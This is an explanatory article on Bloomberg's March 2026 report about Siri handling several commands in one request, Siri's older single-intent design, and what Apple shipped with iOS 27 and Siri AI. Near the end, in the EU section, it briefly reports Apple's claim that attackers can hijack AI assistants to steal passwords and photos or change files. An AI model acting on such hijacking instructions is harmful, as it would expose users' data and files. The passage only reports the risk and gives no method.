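# Siri and several commands in one request: Bloomberg's March 2026 report and what iOS 27 delivered

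## What did Bloomberg report on 31 March 2026?

On 31 March 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Apple was testing a version of Siri, the assistant built into its iPhones, iPads and Macs, that could take several commands at once. A user might ask for the weather, a calendar appointment and a text message in one sentence. At the time, Siri users had to ask for each of those separately.

Apple planned the new ability for iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27, the next versions of its iPhone, iPad and Mac operating systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had changed its numbering, so the iPhone system due in autumn 2025 was called iOS 26 instead of iOS 19. iOS 27 is the autumn 2026 release. Apple previews each new generation some months ahead at its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). On 23 March, Apple (2026) set the conference for 8 to 12 June, so Bloomberg's report came out about ten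 weeks before Apple was due to show the software.

Mark Gurman, who began covering Apple in high school and has worked for Bloomberg since 2016, wrote the report. Bloomberg made him managing editor for global consumer technology and left him in charge of Apple coverage, according to a staff memo printed in *Bloomberg names Gurman its ME of consumer tech* (Roush, 2025). Much of his work uses unnamed sources to describe products that Apple has not announced.

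### The claim and its sourcing

*Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once* (2026), published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, is a reprint of Bloomberg's article. The article cites "people familiar with the matter" for its claims that Apple was testing the feature and that it was developing it for the three systems due later in the year. These people asked Bloomberg not to name them because the work is private. Gurman did not say how many people he had spoken to, or whether any had used the feature. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

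In Gurman's opinion, Siri was also a "laggard" compared with assistants that run on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. With further training to follow instructions, it can usually interpret a loosely worded request, including one with several parts. Gurman wrote that handling several requests together had become standard among these assistants, and that Google's older voice assistant could already do it in the previous decade.

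Other outlets reported the story within a day or so. Babu (2026), in *Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once*, summarised it for Reuters, adding that the improved Siri Apple was preparing would use technology from Google's Gemini model and that Apple had not immediately answered a request for comment. The Apple news sites that covered the feature also took it from Bloomberg. None of these outlets offered a source of its own, so the extra coverage is no reason to be more confident in the claim, which still depends on Gurman's sources.

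The claim was fairly modest, though, because a company can test a feature and then hold it back. Gurman reported that some of the new Siri abilities had a "Preview" label in Apple's internal versions, and he thought Apple might present them as unfinished at launch. AppleInsider thought the label could mean either a beta release (software that the public can use while testing continues) or a release later than the rest of iOS 27. Plans also change after reporters describe them. A week earlier, Gurman had reported that Apple was testing a separate Siri app, and MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) pointed out that he had previously said Apple would not make one.

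Gurman wrote that the existing Siri required people to make requests individually, which needs a small qualification. Siri did accept follow-up requests without a fresh "Siri" or "Hey Siri" each time, an ability that AppleInsider dates to 2023, but each action still needed its own request. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* put the limit at one command "for most requests". Hall noted in *New Siri multitasking upgrade detailed in latest iOS 27 report* that Siri could add several items to a shopping list in one go, which is the nearest thing to an exception. But that is a single kind of action, while checking the weather, adding a calendar entry and sending a message involves three different apps. Siri couldn't handle those together because of how Apple had built it to interpret a sentence.

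### Independent and chained commands

Bloomberg's wording can confuse here, because Gurman wrote of "multiple requests in a single query", and elsewhere of doing three things "in one command". It helps to fix the terms:

- A **request** is everything the user says or types to the assistant in one turn.
- A **command** is one thing the user wants done or answered.
- A **compound request** is a single request that holds two or more commands.

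Gurman's main example is a single request to check the weather, create a calendar appointment and send a message. Hall quotes the sentence, and Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* quotes it in the same words as the reprint, so it is clearly Bloomberg's. Taken at face value, these are **independent commands**, meaning that none needs another's result. The software has to find where each command begins and ends, and match each detail to the right one (the time to the appointment, the name to the message). It can then carry out the commands in any order or all together, and can still add the appointment to the calendar if the weather service is down.

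Readers of Apple news sites may remember a different example, in which the user asks Siri to get directions to a place and then send them to someone in a message. This example appears in MacRumors' account of the Bloomberg report, but not in the text that The Star reprinted. Newspapers do trim agency copy, so a longer version on Bloomberg's own site could have contained it. More likely, MacRumors made it up as an illustration, as AppleInsider seems to have done with its own example of asking for a fifteen-minute timer and then the weather.

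The directions example, whatever its source, shows a harder problem: **chained commands**, in which a later command uses the result of an earlier one. If a user says, "Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Priya," the software has to recognise that "them" means the directions, which do not exist yet. It has to finish the first command before starting the second, and it needs the result in a form that a message can carry, such as a link or a list of turns. A map on the screen answers a request for directions, but the next command can't use it unless the software can also access the route behind it. If two restaurants have the same name, the software must settle which one the user meant before it writes to Priya.

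Bloomberg's article did contain a chained example further down. Gurman wrote that the capability was "pivotal" to more advanced upgrades, which would let Siri retrieve a photo, edit it and send it to a contact. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so if Siri picks the wrong photo, it may edit that photo correctly and send it to somebody.

Whether the commands in a request are independent depends on what the user means, and the list of apps isn't enough to tell. "Check Saturday's weather, put a picnic in my calendar and text Anna that I'm running late" has three independent commands. If the ending were "text Anna the forecast", the message would depend on the weather. Gurman's example is too brief to show which kind of request Apple's testers were trying, and a Siri that could handle independent commands might well have failed at dependent ones.

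### What else was in the report

Most of the rest of the article covered the wider Siri overhaul. Apple was making Siri work more like a chatbot, with its own app, and enabling it to find and summarise information from the web, a project known internally as World Knowledge Answers. The new Siri would also use the user's personal information and what was on the screen.

Apple had also explored a keyboard that would suggest alternative words as well as correct typing errors. Gurman likened it to Grammarly, a writing aid, and said that Apple had not decided whether to release it. MacRumors described the keyboard as also suggesting "grammar fixes", a phrase that is not in the reprinted article. Another Gurman report, *Apple Readies AI Writing Help, App Shortcuts and Wallpapers for iOS 27* (2026), does mention a grammar checker.

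Some coverage of the Siri feature also mentioned a separate plan to let users create routines in Apple's Shortcuts app by describing them in ordinary language. Shortcuts lets people combine several actions into a routine and start them all at once. heise's *Siri* credits the plan to "another report", and 9to5Mac says Nicolás Alvarez found signs of it in Apple's backend code, a find that MacRumors confirmed and published. Gurman's article about writing help also covers Shortcuts, but the reprint of his 31 March article does not mention the app.

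### Two years of promises

Apple had first promised a more capable Siri on 10 June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features across its devices. Apple (2024) said that Siri would be able to take "hundreds of new actions in and across" its own apps and those of other companies. A reader commenting on MacRumors' article about the Bloomberg report asked whether Apple had not already announced the multiple-command feature in 2024.

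The written announcement gives five examples of things to say to the new Siri, and each is a single command, such as "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." Some need several steps behind the scenes. To answer "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would have to find the flight in the user's mail or messages and then look up where the plane is. But the user asks for one thing, and the software works out the steps. With a compound request, the software must also tell apart the several things the user wants. The two abilities overlap a good deal because both need software that can pass a result from one app to another, so it is easy to see why people confused them.

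Apple postponed the plan in March 2025. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) printed a statement that Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy had sent the site. She said that awareness of personal context and the ability to act "within and across your apps" would take longer than Apple had thought, and that the company expected to release these features "in the coming year".

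The problem was reliability. A week or so later, Willison (2025) quoted Gurman's account of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, who then ran Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. That figure describes the features in general, not single steps, but it helps show why a chain of steps fails more often than a single one. If each of the three steps in the photo example worked 80% of the time, and failures were unrelated, the edited photo would reach the right person in about 51% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At two-thirds per step, it would be about 30%. Three independent commands would all succeed equally rarely, but the message would still go out 80% of the time because it wouldn't depend on the other two.

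The photo example goes back at least to August 2025, the summer after that meeting. According to MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025), Gurman told his newsletter readers that they would be able to have Siri find a specific photo, edit it and send it by voice alone. He tied this to a new version of App Intents, the framework through which an app describes its actions to Apple's system.

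Gurman used the example again on 12 February 2026, in *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*. He wrote that Apple had privately aimed to release the new Siri in March with iOS 26.4, but testers had found that it did not always process queries properly or took too long. Apple was now working to spread the features over later releases, possibly as late as iOS 27. The advanced commands inside apps, including the photo sequence, were among the features running late. Test versions had early support for them, but it did not work reliably in all cases.

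Gurman wrote on 31 March that Apple was testing compound requests, only seven weeks after he described software that had trouble with complex queries. That is a reason to take "testing" literally. The new part of the report appears to be the more everyday claim that Siri would accept several unrelated tasks in one sentence, since Gurman had reported the chained photo request more than half a year earlier.

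The report was also one of several in quick succession. Gurman's story about the separate Siri app came out on 24 March. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) described a plan to let competing services work through Siri, as ChatGPT already did. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026), users would get the chatbots from the App Store and choose among them under a setting called "Extensions". By the end of the month, Bloomberg had described most of a new assistant that Apple had not yet shown anyone. Apple presented it on 8 June as Siri AI, a Siri "rebuilt from the ground up" (Apple, 2026).

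## Why could Siri take only one command at a time?

Before iOS 27, Siri turned each request into a single **intent**, the type of action that a system recognises in a command, such as "send message" or "start timer". The details that the action needs, such as who should get the message or how long the timer should run, are its **parameters**. Siri looked for one intent, filled in its parameters and ran it, so it had no way to handle a second command in the same sentence.

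### From speech to action

The clearest description of this design comes from Apple's own researchers. Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, were mainly interested in choosing better training data, but they began by setting out how Siri handled a request:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A program called the Domain Chooser assigns the text to a **domain**, which is a subject area such as weather, music or phone calls. Siri had more than 60 of them.
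3. A second program, the parser, gives every word a label. In "Call Chris", it would mark "Chris" as the person to call.
4. A further step combines the domain and the labels into an intent with its parameters.
5. The intent goes to a component called Actions, which does what the user asked.
6. Siri replies, aloud or on the screen.

The limit arose at step 2. The Domain Chooser was a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It consisted of seven neural networks, each of which gave every domain a probability. Each network's probabilities added up to 1, so one domain's probability could rise only if others fell. Siri took the geometric mean of the seven results and sent the request to the most likely domain.

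Two of the paper's examples are "What is the weather today", which belongs to Weather, and "Call Chris", which belongs to Phone. If a user joined them with "and", the classifier might give Weather 0.50 and Phone 0.45 (these figures are invented). Such close scores do not show that the request contains two commands, because a single ambiguous command can produce them too. For example, Chen and colleagues list "Spell volume" among the classifier's errors. It resembles both "Increase volume", which belongs to Settings, and "Spell climate", which belongs to Dictionary. In any case, the step after the classifier expects one domain.

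Building an assistant this way made sense because choosing a domain makes the rest of the work much easier. Once the software has chosen music, "Hello" in "Play Hello from Adele" is probably a song and not a greeting. The design was also common. In *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) described Amazon's work on matching each thing a user says to one of thousands of domains, and wrote that many mainstream assistants faced the same task.

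Apple's patent *Multi-command single utterance input method* (Gruber, Saddler and colleagues, 2015) describes another way of making the choice. The software uses a map of concepts, called an ontology, to link each action to its parameters. Words activate points on the map, so "pizza" and "hungry" both activate "restaurant". The software then selects "one of the actionable intents", for example the one whose domain has the most active points. If the user says, "Make me a dinner reservation at a sushi place at 7," the software fills in the cuisine and the time, then asks for the missing date and number of diners.

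A patent describes what a company might build, so it is weaker evidence of what ran on iPhones than the 2019 paper. But both describe this part of the process as ending with one intent.

### A timer and a reminder

In a comment under MacRumors' article on the Bloomberg report, a reader joked that Siri would respond to "Start a timer for 30 minutes and remind me when 5 minutes remain" by setting a timer for 35 minutes. The following explanation uses that request to illustrate how the design could go wrong and is not based on a test.

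Speech recognition has no trouble with the sentence. The Domain Chooser then finds "timer", which suggests the clock, and "remind me", which suggests reminders. Suppose the clock wins. The parser now labels the words as if the whole sentence were about a timer. "30 minutes" fits well as the timer's length, but "5 minutes" is also a length of time, and the timer needs only one. The software might:

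- ignore "5 minutes" and start a 30-minute timer with no reminder
- take the later figure and start a five-minute timer
- add the two together, as in the joke.

If reminders win instead, the user might get a reminder in 30 minutes' time that reads "when 5 minutes remain".

The first outcome is the least bad, but it is easy to miss. Siri would confirm the 30-minute timer the user asked for, and the user would discover the problem only when no reminder came.

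Splitting the sentence at "and" would not solve this, because the second half makes no sense alone. The software has to interpret the five minutes as the last five of the timer before it can work out that the reminder is due in 25 minutes. These are chained commands, so the software has to retain the first while it processes the second.

### Why app makers couldn't fix it

Other companies' apps could not get around the limit. Apple opened Siri to them in iOS 10 through SiriKit, a framework that Walker, Newendorp and Peterson presented to developers in *Introducing SiriKit* (2016). SiriKit offered a fixed set of domains and intents, including workouts, messages, payments, photos, ride booking, car settings and restaurant reservations, according to Apple's developer documentation. An app registered for the ones it could handle, and Siri did all the speech and language recognition, according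 to Apple's *Siri for Developers*.

Apple's design guidelines for Siri divide the app's part into three phases. In the "resolve" phase, the app makes sure it has the parameters it needs. If the user wants to message Amy and has several contacts with that name, the app can have Siri ask which one. In the "confirm" phase, the app can check that the user wants to go ahead, which Apple requires for anything involving money. In the "handle" phase, the app does the task. Apple's *Handling an Intent* says that the app should then return a response object, preferably within a few seconds, so that Siri can tell the user what happened.

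All of this concerns one intent. If a user said, "Get me a ride home and text Anna that I'm on my way," a ride-booking app might receive a request for a ride with a pick-up point and a destination. The app did not handle the message to Anna and could not pass those words to a messaging app, and only Apple could change how Siri interpreted the sentence.

SiriKit's successor, App Intents, also divides what apps can do into small actions. Apple described an app intent to developers as "a single, isolated unit of functionality", such as making a calendar event or placing an order. Small actions are easier to combine than large ones, but something has to combine them. According to the developer newsletter *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (2026), Siri AI relies on App Intents and Apple now discourages the use of SiriKit.

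The older framework, SiriKit, is still partly in use, however. In the Apple forum thread *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App Intent schema*, a developer was puzzled that iOS 27 still used a SiriKit intent. The test device turned out not to have Apple Intelligence.

### What Apple has not documented

Apple has documented the order of the steps, the choice of a single domain and how an app receives an intent, but it has not published what the earlier Siri did with the leftover words. Chen and colleagues call their diagram simplified and do not discuss compound requests. A paper from 2019 also does not establish that the design stayed the same until 2026. The claim that the earlier Siri dropped a second command or mistook it for a parameter is therefore an inference from the design, though a fairly safe one.

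Siri also seems to have sometimes mistaken a single request for several. On the MacRumors forum, nfbetancur complained that Siri was answering "you can only make one request at a time" to almost everything. iDrop News' *Support for More Complex Siri Requests* describes a user asking for the temperature "with the windchill" and Siri apologising that it could give only one piece of temperature information at a time.

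To give an answer like that, software has to detect a second request, correctly or not, so some versions of Siri probably checked for compound requests and rejected them. If nfbetancur's account is right, the check didn't work very well, because the commands in the post are ordinary single ones, such as lowering the living-room shade to 50%. But this is one person's complaint, and it's unclear from the post exactly which words triggered the message.

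### The exceptions

MacRumors was right to say "most requests". The main exceptions were in the home, where people could join some commands with "and". iDrop News credits this to iOS 12, which came out in 2018. Hueblog's *Control multiple lamps and rooms with one Siri command* (2020) treats it as a recent addition more than two years later. They disagree about when it arrived, but both found that it soon ran out:

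| What the user asked for | Did it work? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lights in two rooms | Yes | Hueblog, iDrop News |
| Turn on two named lamps | Yes | Hueblog, iDrop News |
| Control a room and a single lamp | No | Hueblog |
| Turn one room on and another off | No | Hueblog |
| Turn one light on and another off | No | iDrop News |
| Turn off a light and set the thermostat | No | iDrop News |

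Hueblog adds that Siri accepted only one "and" per request.

We would expect this pattern from a system that handles one intent at a time. "Turn on the floor lamp and the reading lamp" has one action with two targets, so the software needs only a parameter that can hold a list. Turning one light on and another off takes two actions. The failure with a room and a lamp is odder, because the action could be the same for both. Perhaps everything in the list had to be of the same kind. Adding several items to a shopping list, the exception that Hall mentions, is also one action applied to a list.

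A single command could also affect many devices. Apple's *Control your home with Siri* gives the example "Turn off the lights downstairs", which is one command even though it may switch off a dozen lamps. The same page describes scenes, groups of settings that a user prepares in the Home app. "Siri, good night" could turn off the lights and turn down the heating together. Siri did not have to find two commands in "good night", because the user had already chosen the settings for that scene.

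Shortcuts went further because they could include actions from many apps. A user could build one that fetched the weather, created an appointment and sent a message, the combination in Gurman's report. Such a shortcut avoided the usual limit because, according to Apple's guidelines, Siri recognises its exact spoken phrase without any further language processing. The request never has to go through the Domain Chooser.

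To use a shortcut, the user has to split the request into commands and put them in order beforehand, then remember the shortcut's name. A shortcut can ask for a missing detail as it runs, but it can't handle a new combination of tasks that the user makes up on the spot. A reply to Sharpe's (2020) post on Apple's support forum, *siri doesn't listen after responding*, recommended Shortcuts for anything with several steps.

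The reply also confirmed that users had to activate Siri again before each new question. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 15 gave the same instruction. That changed with iOS 17. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, announced that users could give "back-to-back commands", according to AppleInsider's *How to use back-to-back commands with Siri in iOS 17*.

Apple's iOS 17 guide gives the example "Hey Siri, what's the weather like in San Francisco? What about Cupertino?" It describes this as two requests, the second made immediately after the first, and says that interrupting Siri while it is speaking overrides the first one. Each request could still go through the old process separately. To answer "What about Cupertino?", the software only had to carry over the subject of the previous question and change the city. According to Hall, iOS 18 then improved Siri's memory of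 what the user had just said.

### What Siri's founders wanted

Siri's creators had worked on more ambitious designs. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company as a spin-off from the research institute SRI, according to Robohub, and sold it to Apple for $200 million in 2010, according to The Daily Dot. The ontology dates from before the sale. Gruber's later patent takes its method of searching an ontology from a December 2008 application. *Intelligent automated assistant* (Kittlaus, Brigham and colleagues, 2012), a broader patent on the assistant, claims a priority date of 18 January 2010.

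Even in this kind of design, one intent could lead to several actions. Gruber and colleagues describe a restaurant booking where the software logs on to a reservation service, enters the details, submits the form and then adds the meal to the user's calendar. Programmers had worked out that sequence in advance and stored it with the intent. So Siri could take several actions, but only when the user asked for one thing and a programmer had foreseen the steps.

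Gruber and four colleagues at Apple first filed their proposal for compound requests on 30 May 2014, nearly 12 years before Bloomberg's report. They wrote that someone talking to an assistant could "typically address only a single item, function, or activity at one time", and that having to wait for each task could make people forget the next. Their example was "Navigate to Jessica's house and send her a message that I'm on my way." The software would split this into two parts, check that each was probably a command, and find the intent of each. Users could hold down a button while speaking to show that they had more to say.

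Another Apple patent called *Multi-command single utterance input method* followed on 6 June 2023. The patents show that Apple's engineers knew about the limit and had a plausible way to remove it. They don't show that the method worked well enough to release, and most iPhone users never saw anything like it.

Three of Siri's creators, Kittlaus, Cheyer and Chris Brigham, left Apple and started Viv Labs, according to Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri*. The article described the assistants of the time as "a passel of if/then statements". Viv was instead supposed to write a new program for every request.

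Kittlaus demonstrated Viv in public in 2016 by asking whether it would be warmer than 70 degrees near the Golden Gate Bridge after 5 p.m. in two days' time. To answer, the software has to locate the bridge, work out the date, get a forecast for that place and time, and compare the temperature with 70. MobileSyrup reported that Viv produced a 40-step program for this in 10 milliseconds. According to Robohub, Viv first broke the user's words into goals and values, which determined the apps the program generator used and the information it gave them. Android Authority contrasted this with assistants that picked from a set of ready-made formats.

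Kittlaus called the method "Dynamic Program Generation", and eWeek's *Viv, From the Creators of Siri, Isn't Just Another Digital Assistant* quotes him describing it as a computer science breakthrough. He was presenting his own company's product with a question he had chosen, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how Viv would have handled ordinary users' requests.

The Golden Gate question is a single command, like the question about Mom's flight in Apple's 2024 announcement. The Daily Dot reports that Kittlaus called an Uber, booked a hotel room and sent flowers by voice during the demonstration, but it doesn't say that he asked for all three in one sentence. Viv removed the need for a stored sequence of steps. A program written for one request can include whatever actions the request calls for, so adding a second command would have been easier in Viv than in a system with room for only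 one intent.

### Apple's explanations for the delay

Apple has twice explained publicly why a more capable Siri took so long, and the two accounts do not fit together neatly.

Federighi gave the first explanation in June 2025, in a joint interview reported in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) and *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025). He said Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's underlying architecture. V1 was working by the time of the June 2024 announcement, and Apple used it for the demonstrations there. Apple expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. Its engineers spent months trying to make V1 work better with more app actions and in searches, but they could not get it to the quality Apple wanted. In spring 2025 they decided to move to V2, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

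When Ulanoff asked whether this meant rebuilding Siri completely, Federighi said it did not. He described V1 as "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and said Apple was now extending that half across the whole of Siri.

Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri in 2025, gave a different impression when he spoke to journalists in June 2026, after Apple had announced Siri AI. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that Apple had built a first version the previous year that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling. In a tool call, a language model writes a structured instruction that names an action and fills in its parameters. Rockwell said this version worked, but Apple did not think it delivered the experience it wanted. The company therefore chose a design that needed much bigger changes and, in his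 words, "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up".

TechRadar, which was also at the talk, was not entirely persuaded. Its article *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) suggested that Apple, with its experience, should have known what a modern assistant would require, especially with so many rivals to learn from.

Rockwell's "tore it to the ground" is hard to reconcile with Federighi's statement that V2 was not a fresh start. Rockwell's "first version" may be V1, in which case one of the two men exaggerated. It may also be an early form of V2, which Federighi said was already running inside Apple in June 2025. Apple would then have decided on the complete rebuild after that interview, and both men could have been right when they spoke. The dates slightly favour the second reading, because Rockwell placed the working version in 2025, while V1 was already working in 2024. Both men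 were explaining an embarrassing delay on Apple's behalf, and both put it down to high standards.

Neither man mentioned compound requests in these remarks, but the old design may help explain why adding to it was unsatisfactory. A language model can write one tool call after another, so unlike the Domain Chooser, it does not have to settle on a single category. If Apple attached such a model to the original Siri, though, Apple would still need a way to decide which requests went to the model and which to the older software. "Set a timer for ten minutes and send Anna the photos from Saturday" might need both. Federighi's description of V1 as half an architecture suggests Apple ran into difficulties of this kind, although he did not say so.

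## Did Apple release what was reported?

Apple released most of what Bloomberg described in March 2026, including the rebuilt Siri and its separate app. The exception is the feature in Bloomberg's headline. In its announcements, Apple says that Siri AI can act "across apps", but not that people can give it several commands in one request.

### From announcement to release

Siri AI took about three months to get from Apple's stage to the public, and Apple has kept adding to it since:

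- On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI at WWDC. Developers could test it that day on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, with the Apple Watch to follow.
- By 15 July, members of the public could download a test version of iOS 27, which Smith (2026) previewed for Engadget in *iOS 27 preview*.
- On 14 September, Apple released iOS 27. Siri AI came with it as a beta for devices set to English, according to The Free Press Journal's *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27*.
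- On 26 October, Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported. The 27.2 system updates came out the same day, according to Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*.
- On 3 November, Apple began letting developers connect any app to Siri AI in test versions of iOS 27.3 and its sister systems. Tsai (2026) collected the notice and developers' reactions in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*.

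iOS 27.3 was still in testing in late November. Its second beta lets Siri use Health data and the full text of a web page, according to Levytam (2026), in *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2*. On 22 November, Espósito (2026), in *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027*, still counted Siri AI improvements among the things to come.

The newly connected apps will take longer to arrive. Developers can test them internally now but can't submit them to the App Store until spring, as Levytam (2026) noted in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*.

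### The report and the outcome

Readers can check each report against Apple's release notes for iOS 27, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprints unedited. The table includes two plans from other reports that spring: AI in the Shortcuts app and access for rival assistants. On the second plan, *iOS 27 Features, Release Date, Eligible Devices and More* (Jain, 2026) still described support for other companies' AI models as "reportedly on the way" after Apple's June announcement.

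| Report | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands in one request | Not announced under that description; Apple released "app actions" | Apple, 9to5Mac |
| A keyboard that corrects errors and suggests other words | Changed: Siri AI proofreads as people type | Apple, 9to5Mac |
| Shortcuts that users create by describing them | Released as "Describe a Shortcut" | 9to5Mac |
| A "Preview" label | Changed: released as a beta | Apple, The Free Press Journal |
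| A separate Siri app | Announced in June, released in September | Apple, 9to5Mac |
| Rival assistants working through Siri | Left out of the June announcement and the release notes | Apple, 9to5Mac, Jain |

What Apple announced partly matches the reported keyboard. The announced features are part of Siri AI's writing tools and work in Apple's apps and most third-party apps. Automatic proofreading is closer to the grammar checker in Gurman's other report. Siri AI can also give "tips and suggestions" on a piece of writing, which may include different words, but Apple doesn't say the keyboard itself offers them.

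Only the wording of the label changed. AppleInsider correctly guessed that "Preview" might mean a beta. Apple does not seem to have dropped the beta label since, as no headline in its newsroom up to mid-November announces an end to it.

Access for rival assistants is harder to judge, but Apple probably postponed or dropped it, at least for the September release. Letting people choose among chatbots inside Siri would be a big change, and Apple would have had little reason to leave it out of both documents if it had been ready. However, the release notes end their list of AI features with "And more", so the feature could exist without being listed.

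The same caution applies to compound requests, but their release would be easier to miss. Apple could let Siri accept two commands in a sentence without adding a button or menu, and without announcing the change. Access for rivals needs a settings page and agreements with other companies, so people would notice whether it was there.

### How Apple describes the feature

The closest match to Bloomberg's report in Apple's June press release is the statement that Siri AI "lets users get things done across apps". One of Apple's examples, "editing and sharing a set of photos", is very nearly the chained photo request in Gurman's reports. However, Apple doesn't say whether a user can ask for both in one sentence or has to ask Siri to share the photos after it has edited them.

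Another example in the press release clearly takes more than one request. A user gets a text about a potluck, brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. The user makes the decisions between steps. Siri has to use the recipe from earlier in the conversation, but it doesn't have to handle two commands in a single request.

Apple's demonstration at WWDC went further. The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple’s new Siri AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes an employee asking Siri about a dessert his daughter had mentioned. Siri AI found her text message about coconut cookies, then included them in a party menu and shared the menu with a group chat. The story does not quote what the employee said at each point, so he could equally have asked for the menu and the group message in one compound request or in two separate ones.

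The demonstration also depended on the messages being in Apple's own app. The Star reported that Siri AI couldn't find messages in WhatsApp because it had no access to that service.

The written feature lists are more modest. The release notes mention only "app actions". The "Take action in more apps" section of Apple's overview of the new features gives two examples: editing a message the user has just sent, and adding a song playing in the car to a workout playlist. The second may take a couple of steps, since Siri has to identify the song before adding it, but the user gives only one command.

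None of these examples contains independent commands like those in Bloomberg's weather, appointment and message request. Apple has publicly described something close to the chained actions in the report, which are harder, but has said nothing about the everyday use of several independent commands in one request.

Apple is more explicit about Shortcuts. It says that a user can describe a task and Shortcuts "connects actions across multiple apps to get it done". Someone could presumably describe the weather, appointment and message routine in a sentence and get a shortcut that does all of it. The user no longer has to put the actions together by hand, but the result is a routine to keep and run again, which is an indirect way to handle a one-time request.

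Some journalists have used broader language than Apple. TechRepublic's *Apple Prepares Siri for Multi-Step AI Requests in iOS 27*, an article about the Bloomberg report, said users would "stack multiple requests into a single command". After the June announcement, TechRepublic's *Apple iOS 27* said that Siri AI could "perform multiple actions in sequence". AppleInsider wrote in October of "multi-step tasks". The two later descriptions would also be true of an assistant that took several steps to carry out a single command, so they don't confirm the feature Bloomberg described.

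At least one developer noticed the gap too, and asked in a thread on Apple's developer forum called *App Intents* how Siri AI would "chain multiple intents to fulfill a compound natural-language request".

Apple's most direct statement came in the developer notice of 3 November, which Tsai quotes. It introduces "skills", written instructions that developers can add to their apps. For complex requests, these "teach Siri AI how to combine several actions into a single experience". This confirms that Siri AI can take several actions in response to one request, but not that the request can contain several commands. For example, a single command to book a table might require four actions in a restaurant app.

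Apple said little about a feature that Bloomberg thought worth a headline, possibly out of caution. It had promised actions across apps in 2024 and then postponed them, so it had good reason not to promise that Siri would understand any combination of tasks. Or Apple may not have thought of it as a feature and seen no need to advertise it, since requests with several parts were already standard among rival assistants, as Gurman had noted.

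The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Apple showed Siri AI making a menu from a message and then sharing it, which is harder than checking the weather and adding an appointment. Either way, Apple's silence is poor evidence that Siri AI can't take several commands at once, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Which devices and languages have it

Installing iOS 27 is not enough to get Siri AI. According to Apple, it needs one of these:

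- an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later model
- an iPad with an M1 chip or later, or the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip
- a Mac with an M1 chip or later, or the MacBook Neo
- an Apple Vision Pro
- an Apple Watch Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, or SE 3, with a suitable iPhone nearby.

Many phones can therefore run iOS 27 but not Siri AI. The footnotes to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) describe speed tests of iOS 27 on two of them, an iPhone 11 Pro Max and a standard iPhone 15.

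Only some of the newer supported devices get the most expressive voices and the improved dictation. On the iPhone, these features need an iPhone Air or an iPhone 17 Pro or later. Apple says they require its most powerful on-device model, but does not list app actions among the features that do.

As of December 2026, Siri AI works in English and the five languages Apple added in October. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports more languages, including German, Italian and Chinese. A German speaker may therefore have the AI photo editing tools but still have to use Siri AI in another language.

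Some Apple Intelligence features also have daily limits. Apple said in June that the limits applied to features that use its powerful server models, such as image generation, and that most paid iCloud+ plans would raise them. According to Levytam, the second iOS 27.3 beta introduced daily AI limits with different iCloud+ tiers.

### The European Union and China

People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, but not on an iPhone or iPad. In its main press release of 8 June, Apple said that Apple Watch users in the EU would also have Siri AI. In a separate statement the same day, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), it said they would not, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. The second statement was correct, and in November Apple's Irish website still listed the watch with the iPhone and iPad as "not initially available".

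Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access to some of the functions their own products use. According to Apple, regulators think the law would entitle other companies' assistants to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Apple says this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change files.

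Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before the intermediary, which it would introduce gradually over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission did not agree to any of its proposals.

This is only Apple's description of the negotiation, and phrases such as "extreme interpretation" are its own. The security risk is real, but Apple's plan also raised a competition problem, because Siri AI could have had abilities that its rivals lacked for up to a year and a half. The DMA exists to prevent that kind of advantage.

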